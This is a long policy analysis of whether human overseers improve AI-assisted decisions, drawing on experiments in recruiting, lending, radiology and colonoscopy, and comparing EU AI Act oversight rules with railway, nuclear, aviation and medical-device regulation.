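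The compact is still only a proposal and binds nobody. *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the institute plans to publish draft technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and that Britain hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had already called for a global compact that would include effective human oversight at the G20 in November 2025, according to *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* (The Telegraph India). But President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026). A demanding agreement is therefore unlikely unless the American position changes.

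Even a signed compact might not be legally binding. The G20's 2019 AI principles were explicitly non-binding (Turobov, 2025, *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*). If the compact follows that model, each government would have to pass its own law before companies had any duty to keep people in control.

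## Does a human overseer improve AI-assisted decisions?

In experiments, people who review an AI system's output usually catch some of its errors, miss others and add a few of their own. Whether the reviewed output is more accurate than the AI's own depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often the reviewer wrongly overrules it, and whether the two make mistakes on different cases. Most laws on oversight are based on the assumption that the reviewer helps.

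Many experiments compare people who have an AI system with people who do not, which shows whether the AI is useful. To find out whether the overseer is useful, researchers have to compare a person working with the AI to the AI alone.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green made the best-known case against these laws in a 2022 law journal article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green collected 41 laws, bills, court rulings and official documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches.

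| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token reviewer is enough to escape the rule |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People overrule algorithms badly |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | The things that make input meaningful rarely improve decisions |

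The sample is not representative of all such policies. Ten of the fourteen documents in the discretion group concern just two kinds of controversial American tool, one that scores criminal defendants and one that scores families reported for child neglect.

Green argues that people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies require, and that the policies still reassure the public, so agencies can adopt faulty systems and leave their staff to take the blame.

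The objection to the first approach has weakened somewhat since 2022. In the Uber and *SCHUFA* cases, courts looked at what the human reviewer actually contributed, so using a token reviewer to avoid Article 22 is now riskier. But a right to human review after the decision still helps only people who know to ask for it.

Green cites evidence that people make two opposite mistakes when they have discretion over an algorithm's output. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges often overruled scores that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The judges may have known something the score left out, but that does not easily explain the racial gap. Green also cites a counterexample from Allegheny County,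 Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff managed to override many of their algorithm's errors.

Policies that require "meaningful" input generally call for a reviewer who can overrule the system, understands it, and weighs all the other relevant information. Green argues that most judges and officials can already overrule algorithms but tend to do so badly, and that explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports a later randomised trial that supports the point about explanations. American clinicians in the trial used systematically biased AI, and showing them how the model had reached its result did not meaningfully offset the bias.

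The third demand, independent judgement, runs into automation bias, which training reduces but does not remove.

### Recruiters and lenders who knew the AI was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. These participants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay.

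The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left both out, which lowered measured accuracy from about 91 percent to 84.5 percent.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each looked at twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic one. The experimenters told those with advice which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

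The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, so the warning made no visible difference. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Because they followed the generic AI so loosely, their choices were probably less discriminatory than the AI's would have been, though some bias remained. They followed the fair AI's advice just as loosely.

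The way the experimenters paid people may partly explain this. Recruiters earned more when the applicant they chose got more sums right, and lenders earned more when borrowers repaid more, so nobody earned anything by being fair. Unfortunately, this is realistic, since in follow-up interviews and workshops the participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had the power and knowledge to correct the AI but lacked the intention.

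The design also removed one of the best reasons for involving a person. The professionals saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used, and could not phone anyone or read a cover letter. They told the researchers that their value lay in judging an applicant's particular situation, which this experiment could not test. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

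EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house group for policy experiments, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The results show that oversight alone is insufficient, but it is harder to establish that oversight may perpetuate discrimination without comparing the overseers' choices with those of the AI alone.

### When people and AI did better together

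Older results were discouraging. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone.

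Such an average hides large differences between tasks. In one experiment, run from a hospital in Beijing, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. Each read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis and once without. The researchers randomly chose who would have the AI first. They also showed the clinicians how reliable each AI diagnosis was likely to be, and warned them not to depend on the AI completely.

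The clinicians were right 87.2 percent of the time alone and 96.4 percent of the time with the AI. The published breakdown of the 8,000 readings shows that the AI's diagnosis was right in 90.9 percent of them, so clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone.

| | Share of all readings |
|---|---|
| AI wrong, clinician using it right | 6.1% |
| AI wrong, clinician using it also wrong | 3.0% |
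| AI right, clinician using it wrong | 0.6% |
| Both right | 90.3% |

The clinicians caught about two-thirds of the AI's errors and rarely overruled it when it was right. This poses a problem for one of Green's general arguments, that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, and then ask those same people to check them. The 15 clinicians without training in sports medicine were right 79 percent of the time alone, well below the AI, but 95.5 percent of the time with it. A less accurate judge can still improve on a more accurate one if the two tend to err on different cases and the less accurate one has some idea when to defer.

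The AI also did harm in 132 readings, in which a clinician who had been right without it gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong diagnosis. These errors made up nearly half of all mistakes in the AI-assisted round. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, which suggests that overseers cannot reliably report whether they defer too much.

These results also depend on the AI being wrong fairly often. Suppose the same clinicians kept catching two-thirds of the errors and wrongly overruling about 0.7 percent of the correct diagnoses. They would then add more errors than they removed if the AI's error rate fell below about 1 percent. With a better system, though, the rates at which they caught errors and overruled correct diagnoses would probably both change.

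### Withholding the AI's worst advice

In the knee experiment, clinicians did worse with the AI's diagnosis than without it when the AI's output fell in a middle range, where it was least sure. The researchers estimated that a design that hid the diagnoses most likely to mislead would have prevented 41.7 percent of the cases in which the AI misled a clinician. They did not test this design, but calculated the figure from the readings they already had, assuming that clinicians who weren't shown a diagnosis would decide as they had without the AI.

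*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea for AI that is less accurate for some groups of patients. A second model audits the first and withholds predictions that are likely to be poor, so clinicians don't have to ignore them on the screen. The researchers found that this can improve the joint performance of clinicians and AI. But the auditor can withhold only the errors it can predict, and a clinician who knows about the auditor may trust the remaining advice too much.

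Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Green counts this among the more promising designs and cites experiments in which it improved the results. It takes more time, which is presumably why employers do not use it everywhere. Using it only for a sample of cases would take less time, and would also show how often people's independent decisions differ from the AI's suggestions.

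### Do overseers lose the skill they need?

Overseers need skill of their own to catch a machine's errors, and Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people lose their skills when a machine does the work for them. Two colonoscopy studies have tested this with medical AI, with conflicting results.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during an examination. The system was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after the doctors had become used to it.

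Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the missed growths may have been mostly the less dangerous ones. But a study this size could easily fail to detect a small change in something so rare.

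The researchers did not assign the two periods at random, and each lasted only about three months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists the season, changes in the mix of patients and general trends as other possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

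In June 2026, a Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

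| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their figure afterwards, without the AI, still appeared higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors therefore hadn't lost skill, but they hadn't measurably learned from the AI either.

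The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because a moderate drop in the odds of finding a polyp, around 15 to 20 percent, would fit both. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds after using AI were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with a range of 0.53 to 0.89. The studies also measured different things, and the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without AI, which may be worse for attention than stopping permanently.

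Even if the loss is real, it might be worth accepting. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the rate rises by 8.1 points when the AI is on and falls by 6 points when it is off, patients as a group gain as long as the AI is on for more than about 43 percent of examinations. This estimate is rough because the trials and the Polish study involved different doctors. It also leaves out the overseer's job of catching growths that the AI fails to mark, which a doctor who has stopped looking for growths unaided is less likely to do.

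### Recruiters who looked beyond the list

Some of the more encouraging evidence comes from the everyday work of recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact candidates about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can consider or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies to see how evenly each way of working treated women and men.

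The ratio is the share of women's CVs selected divided by the share of men's, so 1 means equal treatment. If recruiters contact 10 of every 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.7 means they contact 7 of every 1,000 women.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used them and also searched | 0.85 |

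Recruiters improved on the AI both by choosing from its list and by searching for other candidates themselves. The ratio was 0.79 among the people they contacted from the list and 0.88 among the candidates they added through their own searches, so the searches brought the larger improvement. A reviewer who can only accept or reject recommendations cannot add candidates in this way, and one who never looks past the list makes the same errors of omission as Skitka's students.

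The recruiters decided which vacancies to use the AI for, so those vacancies may have differed from the others in ways that affected the ratio. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The ratio measures equality between two groups, not whether recruiters picked the best candidates. It is also unclear why the recruiters did better, because the portal hides names, photographs and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the AI may have learned a bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

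The Danish and Italian-German results need not conflict. Jobindex's recruiters could search a whole database and read full CVs, while the Joint Research Centre's participants chose between two short profiles. Human overseers can contribute more when they can find out more independently of the AI.

### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, which makes review harder because the person has to judge actions while the work is still under way. Programming agents often ask permission before running a command or changing a file, and each request is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

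Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for approval. It warned that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. In an analysis published that February, it found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

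Many users thus seem to move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. This may be sensible, because someone who steps in when an agent heads in the wrong direction could be a better overseer than someone who approves eighty actions an hour.

The figures do not show which of these people catch more errors. To find out, a company would have to plant harmful requests, as with the CV tool, and count how many its users refuse. Users who switch approval off altogether would need a different test of how quickly they notice the damage and whether they can undo it.

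### The moral crumple zone

M.C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the system and those who built or bought it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The person blamed is usually the one nearest to the accident, and often had little control over the system.

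Green applies the idea to a 2020 case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system immediately blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

This case fits Elish's description only in part. The match was plainly wrong, and the detective could have compared the pictures, looked for other evidence and declined to seek an arrest, so the detective deserves some of the blame. But by the chief's account, the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. A department that relies on its detectives to reject 24 of every 25 matches should expect them to miss some. The chief and the companies had accepted that risk, and disciplining the detective did nothing to reduce it.

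Australia's Robodebt scheme is nearly the reverse, since its main fault was in the calculation. The program took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student received benefits for half the year while earning nothing, then earned $2,000 a fortnight for the other half. The program would have treated the student as earning $1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and calculated a debt that did not exist.

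A reviewer who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct. If the workload allowed, a reviewer could have asked for payslips and cancelled that student's debt, but nobody at that level could change the method for everyone else. Some staff objected, but their managers carried on. Senior officials and ministers had the power to stop the scheme.

In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, severely criticised ministers and senior officials, who received much of the blame. The front-line staff had little control, as Elish's idea would predict, but the blame did not stay with them. Moving it upwards took years and a public inquiry, which most failures of automated systems never get.

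### Do oversight policies make faulty systems acceptable?

The second step of Green's argument is harder to test than the first. The article's best illustration is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score at sentencing. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, and relied partly on the judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if the score may change one, the judge's discretion has not corrected its faults.

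This is a fair criticism of how the court justified that sentence, but it does not apply to every use of a score. A score can reasonably tip a close case without deciding the others. A court would need to know whether judges who see the score make better decisions in close cases, but none of the policies Green surveyed required an agency to test how well people worked with an algorithm before using it.

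Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise. When critics objected, it sought to reassure them by describing the result as only a "second opinion" that an adviser would review. Examples like this make it plausible that promises of oversight help agencies introduce poor systems, but they don't show how many of those systems the agencies would have abandoned without the promise of human review. The EU AI Act requires oversight in addition to compliance with rules on data, accuracy and testing, so a provider cannot lawfully use a human reviewer to excuse a system that breaks those rules.

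Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it, based on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone when the decision requires much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision requires little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency should rely mostly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. In intermediate cases, an agency should normally leave the decision to people unless experiments show that the algorithm improves it. Green would first test members of the public in a laboratory, since they are cheap to recruit, then test the officials who will use the system, and keep monitoring them afterwards.

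The results from the knee scans and Jobindex are the kind of evidence this approach requires. They support oversight in those settings and give hospitals and employers elsewhere a reason to test oversight themselves before relying on it.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Even if a program made fewer mistakes than any official, there would still be reasons to involve one. Some decisions have no correct answer to predict. For example, a housing officer with one free flat may have to choose between a family with a sick child and a man who sleeps in his car. A program could estimate how much each would suffer without the flat, but somebody still has to decide what the council owes each of them and answer for that choice.

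Officials who deal with the public also have to treat everyone alike while responding to individual circumstances, and these aims conflict. A fixed rule is better for treating people alike, but a person with discretion can respond to their circumstances. HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending in its project on the human in the loop, considers human judgement indispensable for ambiguous loan applications. A loan officer may accept that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave, partly because this helps her predict repayment more accurately. She may also, out of fairness, excuse a form that arrived a day late because the applicant was in hospital.

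The freedom to override an algorithm also lets a prejudiced official be generous only to some people, as the evidence on American judges suggests. An agency that allows overrides therefore has to record them and check who benefits. Green recommends tracking overrides for racial disparities.

People also care about how an institution treats them. Green cites research which found that people trust algorithmic decisions less, see them as less fair, and find being evaluated by a machine dehumanising. An official who listens and gives reasons can address that complaint even if the decision stays the same. The official needs enough time to hear the person and enough authority to change the decision, because a hearing before someone without that authority is likely to make the complaint worse.

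## How do the AI rules compare with those for aircraft, trading, railways and reactors?

Regulators of aircraft, trains and reactors examine both the machine and the people who run it. The EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for the machine and the deployer responsible for the people, and usually no authority checks before use how well the two fit together. Crootof and colleagues think AI lawmakers could learn from three American regimes, for railways, nuclear power and medical devices. All three draw on human factors engineering, which fits equipment, procedures and training to what people can do.

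### Keeping the train driver involved

In 2008 a commuter train near Los Angeles passed a red signal while its driver was texting, and 25 people died in a collision. Congress then required positive train control, which stops a train automatically to prevent certain accidents. Since the end of 2020, these systems have generally governed operations on the main lines that need them, which now cover nearly 59,000 route miles, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024).

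The driver still drives, and the machine watches for mistakes. This is close to what Fitts proposed in 1951, but a driver who knows that the machine will brake may pay less attention. Appendix E to part 236 of the federal railway rules tells designers to guard against this. As reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 236*, it requires a design that gives the operator active tasks, feedback on their results and information about what the automation is doing. Designers must also consider several ways of keeping the operator active:

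- having the operator start the train's movements and stay "in-the-loop" for at least 30 minutes at a time;
- reporting what the system did automatically and why;
- warning the operator in advance when they will have to act;
- evening out the workload.

Crootof and colleagues present the 30 minutes as a firm requirement, but it appears in a list of methods that designers "must consider". The appendix also does not define what a driver must do to count as in the loop, or give a reason for the half-hour figure.

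Its rules on displays are much more exact. An operator should never have to remember more than three "chunks" of information at once. Safety-critical controls must take more than one deliberate movement to activate. A group of displays may use at most seven colours and must still work in monochrome. The alarm for a minor fault must be less startling than the alarm for a serious one. Regulators can be this specific because they know what a train driver does. But such rules become dated. The appendix, from 2010, still requires screens to meet an ergonomics standard from 1988.

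Under separate recommended practices for locomotive electronics, companies should write down their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. Such a record should include assumptions like Boeing's that pilots would react within four seconds.

### The control room at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. But a reactor core stays hot after shutdown, so cooling water has to keep flowing. Pressure rose in the cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve then stuck open instead of closing, and water escaped through it for more than two hours.

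A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Aviation rules had already dealt with the same kind of mismatch in autopilot displays.

No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. That level was high. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators, afraid of filling the system completely, cut this to less than 100. Much of the core was then above water for long periods and partly melted. The commission concluded that even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone.

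The automatic system was therefore right, and its overseers overruled it. They had the authority and controls that most oversight laws require, but the information in the control room misled them.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even on ordinary days. Two other lights showed that closed valves were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of these lights, and the operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves, according to Physics Today.

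Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, built a full-size model of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through the first 150 minutes. A short operator at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels behind. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels to make sense of them. Their training fully met government standards, but only 5 percent of it took place in a simulator.

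Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors came from the equipment, procedures and training rather than from deficiencies in the operators. They said this fully agreed with the President's Commission, but the passage they quote gives the crew a larger role. It states that inappropriate operator action was the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, and that the other deficiencies made such an accident "eventually inevitable".

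In September 1977, the same type of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had interfered with the emergency cooling there too. Little harm followed because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and operators shut a backup valve after about twenty minutes. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do if it happened again.

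### What the nuclear regulator changed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now requires certain applicants to submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles" before they commit to building it. The timing is sensible because it is easy to move a display on a drawing. The rule is one sentence long, and the detail is in the guidance that NRC staff use in their reviews, including a 563-page guideline on displays, alarms, workstations and automation.

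The accident also led the NRC to overhaul operator training and staffing. Plants must notify the agency immediately of significant events, and at least two of its inspectors work full-time at each plant. Reactor operators traditionally need individual licences, much as pilots do.

Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, makes an exception for plants that can show they would meet the safety criteria in an accident without relying on any human action. At these plants, "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones, as Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains. At other plants, companies can adjust the number of licensed operators based on analyses, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC published the final rules on 30 March 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected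 NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

Bainbridge would probably have approved of the engineering, because she wanted automatic protection wherever people could not respond in time. But the pumps at Three Mile Island also worked without human help, and operators turned them down. A plant designed to be safe without human help must also stay safe when people interfere with it.

The older rules may change as well. In July 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The proposal would revise the section that contains the control room rule, mainly to make application requirements less prescriptive and to remove wording that suits only conventional reactors.

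### Testing medical devices on their users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires human factors testing for certain devices in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes. One example is the external cardiac compressor, a machine that pushes on a patient's chest after the heart stops. The manufacturer must validate that the design and labelling are "sufficient for effective use by the intended user".

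The FDA's guidance is less specific than the railway rules. It recommends an interface that is "logical and intuitive to use" and focuses more on where people will use the device, such as a noisy ward or a moving ambulance. This makes sense because manufacturers cannot control the conditions in those places.

The guidance suggests testing at least fifteen people from each distinct group of users. Fifteen people are enough to expose many bad designs but not to show that mistakes are rare. If all fifteen use the device correctly, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 18 percent. The test also measures whether people can operate the device, so an AI system that suggests diagnoses would need a further test of whether doctors notice when it is wrong.

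### The regimes side by side

The table compares American rules for aircraft, railways, reactors and medical devices with European rules for algorithmic trading and high-risk AI.

| | Aircraft | Trading | Railways | Reactors | Medical devices | High-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the system? | FAA | The firm | Federal Railroad Administration | NRC | FDA, for most Class II devices | Usually the provider |
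| Does the overseer need a licence? | Yes, often for the specific model | No, but the firm must train staff | Drivers need a certificate | Yes, with the new exception | Depends on the user | No, but the deployer must ensure competence |
| Is response time specified? | "Reasonable period"; regulator checks key assumptions | Alert within 5 seconds; people respond "in a timely manner" | Advance warning, no set time | Case by case, in the safety analysis | No general figure | No |
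| Who can stop it? | Either pilot can disconnect the autopilot | Trading and compliance staff, and automatic limits | Driver or system can stop the train | Operators or automatic shutdown | Usually the user | Overseer; deployer must suspend risky use |
| Do real users test it? | Pilots, in simulators and flight | Firms test software, not staff reactions | Designers must test decision aids | Operators, in simulators | Yes, for certain devices | No explicit duty |
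| How do people report incidents? | Accidents to investigators; near misses in confidence | Major IT incidents to the regulator | Accidents to the regulator | Significant events to the regulator at once | Deaths and serious injuries to the FDA or manufacturer | Serious incidents to national authorities |
| Who answers for failure? | Airline, manufacturer and captain | The firm | Railway, and sometimes the driver | Plant owner, and sometimes the operator | Manufacturer, hospital or clinician | Provider and deployer, each for its part |

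A company that needs an outside agency's approval has to produce evidence before anyone is hurt. Updates can require approval too. In July 2025, 21 railways jointly asked for approval of new train control software that would change what drivers see on their screens, according to PolicyRisk's *Twenty-One Railroads Seek Approval for a Train-Safety Software Update* (2025). By contrast, the provider of a CV-screening tool can normally declare for itself that the tool complies with the AI Act. Outside approval does not guarantee safety, however. The FAA certified the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes, and the training at Three Mile Island met the official standards before the accident there.

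Licences set a minimum standard of skill that an employer cannot lower when it is short of staff. The United States is moving towards requiring fewer licences. PolicyRisk's *Railroad Regulators Backtrack* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the railway regulator proposed cancelling a 2024 rule that would have made railways certify their dispatchers. It would not make sense to license every recruiter who uses a scoring tool, but the AI Act does not require a standard examination even for overseers of the most consequential systems.

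None of the regimes sets a single deadline for responding to every emergency, and a maximum response time would make little sense for most office work. A recruiter, for example, usually has too little time per file. A *minimum* review time would be more useful, or at least a duty to show that the workload leaves enough time, but the AI Act includes neither.

Every regime lets someone stop or override the machine, but several also limit when a person may do so. Pilots must normally follow an order from a collision-avoidance system, and Crootof and colleagues note that some aircraft do not let a pilot override certain protective commands when there is very little time to react. Article 14 of the AI Act gives no comparable attention to the harm an overseer can do by stopping a system that is right. That harm is usually small in recruitment but could be large in a hospital or a power grid.

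The clearest gap is in testing with users. A provider can comply with much of Article 14 on paper without watching a recruiter use the tool, unless authorities read "effectively" strictly or the draft standard keeps its test for automation bias. The FDA's approach seems the easiest to borrow because it does not assume a highly trained user. It tests whether the design works for the people who will use the device.

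The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, normally within fifteen days. Providers need not report near misses, such as a batch of wrong rejections that a recruiter noticed and reversed. Aviation's confidential reports and the nuclear industry's shared operating experience exist largely to catch near misses like the one at Davis-Besse.

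Companies carry most of the legal responsibility in all six regimes. Pilots, train drivers and reactor operators can also lose their qualifications, which gives them a personal reason to be careful and some protection against pressure from managers. A reactor operator whose manager wants to break a rule can reply that she would lose her licence, but a recruiter whose manager wants faster approvals can't give that reason.

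### Was the draft AI Act an example to avoid?

Crootof and colleagues used the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act as an "anti-example". They praised it for requiring risk assessment, automatic logs and monitoring after sale, but also made several criticisms. The final text addresses some of these criticisms better than others.

Their most concrete complaint was that the draft only required users of a system, now called deployers, to follow the provider's instructions. It did not require users to train overseers, give them authority or protect them from fatigue. Article 26 now requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but it still does not mention fatigue, working hours or caseload.

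They also objected that splitting duties between provider and user left nobody responsible for the human-machine system as a whole. The final Act keeps the split but narrows the gap by requiring public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and describe how they will carry out human oversight. The assessment does not require them to test that oversight, and a supermarket chain that screens CVs generally does not have to provide even a description.

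A third criticism was that the draft required many abilities of the overseer, who had to "fully understand" the system, but did little about known human weaknesses. This could overload overseers and leave them to take the blame. Lawmakers replaced "fully" with a more modest requirement, and the duties fall on companies rather than on the overseer. But it is still left to the overseer to "remain aware of" automation bias, so the criticism partly applies.

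The final Act does least about their last two points. Most providers of the systems in Annex III still assess themselves, whereas the NRC can refuse to approve a control room. And no one has settled how to verify that an overseer protects fundamental rights. Crootof and colleagues doubted that anyone could, because the goals are so vague. Their doubt seems too pessimistic for tasks such as CV screening, where an employer can at least count how many planted errors recruiters catch, but it is reasonable for contested ideas such as fairness.

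The anti-example has therefore become a half-finished example. It now regulates both the equipment and the staff, but separately.

### Inserting or removing a person

Jones argued more broadly in 2015 that laws backfire when they simply insert or remove a person, basing this on how much the person and the machine depend on each other. Three of her five American and European case studies concern removing people: railway safety legislation, court rulings on warrantless searches, and automated traffic enforcement. The other two, on robocalls and Europe's right to a human decision, concern keeping them involved.

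Railways appear among her examples of failure and among the successes of Crootof and colleagues because the two accounts are about different layers of law. A statute can order railways to install a machine that stops trains, and engineers and regulators then have to work out what is left for the driver to do. Appendix E is an attempt to work that out.

Jones illustrates the alternative with a 2005 chess tournament that let people team up with computers. Two amateurs won, beating a supercomputer and teams of grandmasters. They were weaker players but better at working with their machines. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed the result to a better process. A law that required "a grandmaster in the loop" would have required skill at chess but not a good process for working with the computer.

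She proposes seven principles for legislation, including risk assessment, detecting and correcting errors, testing for discrimination, and comparing different ways of dividing the work between person and machine. This comparison would be the most useful addition to the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee a system but not that anyone check whether another division of labour would work better.

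Five chosen cases cannot show how often simple rules fail, but the history of Article 22 of the GDPR supports her argument, since companies could try to avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer. Most of the AI Act does more than add a person. Its requirement that two people verify a biometric match comes closest to doing only that, because the second person adds little if they trust the first.

### How far does the comparison hold?

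Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that their three examples come from fields where failure can kill, where expert agencies regulate heavily, and where not every rule concerns automation. Such costly regulation may be harder to justify elsewhere. Goldenfein goes further in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, arguing that studies that bring human factors engineering into law end up treating all automation as equivalent. He separates three legal roles: the final decision-maker, the system operator and the "supply chain input". A train driver is an operator, while a loan officer who signs refusals is a final decision-maker. Rules that help the driver stay alert may do little to help the loan officer judge fairly.

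A train also has a narrow job, moving along a track, and designers can list most of the ways it can go wrong. A general-purpose chatbot might write letters and sort CVs, and nobody can prepare a 563-page guideline for everything it might do. This objection has less force against the AI Act because Annex III regulates particular uses, and sorting CVs is a fairly narrow task even when a general-purpose system does it.

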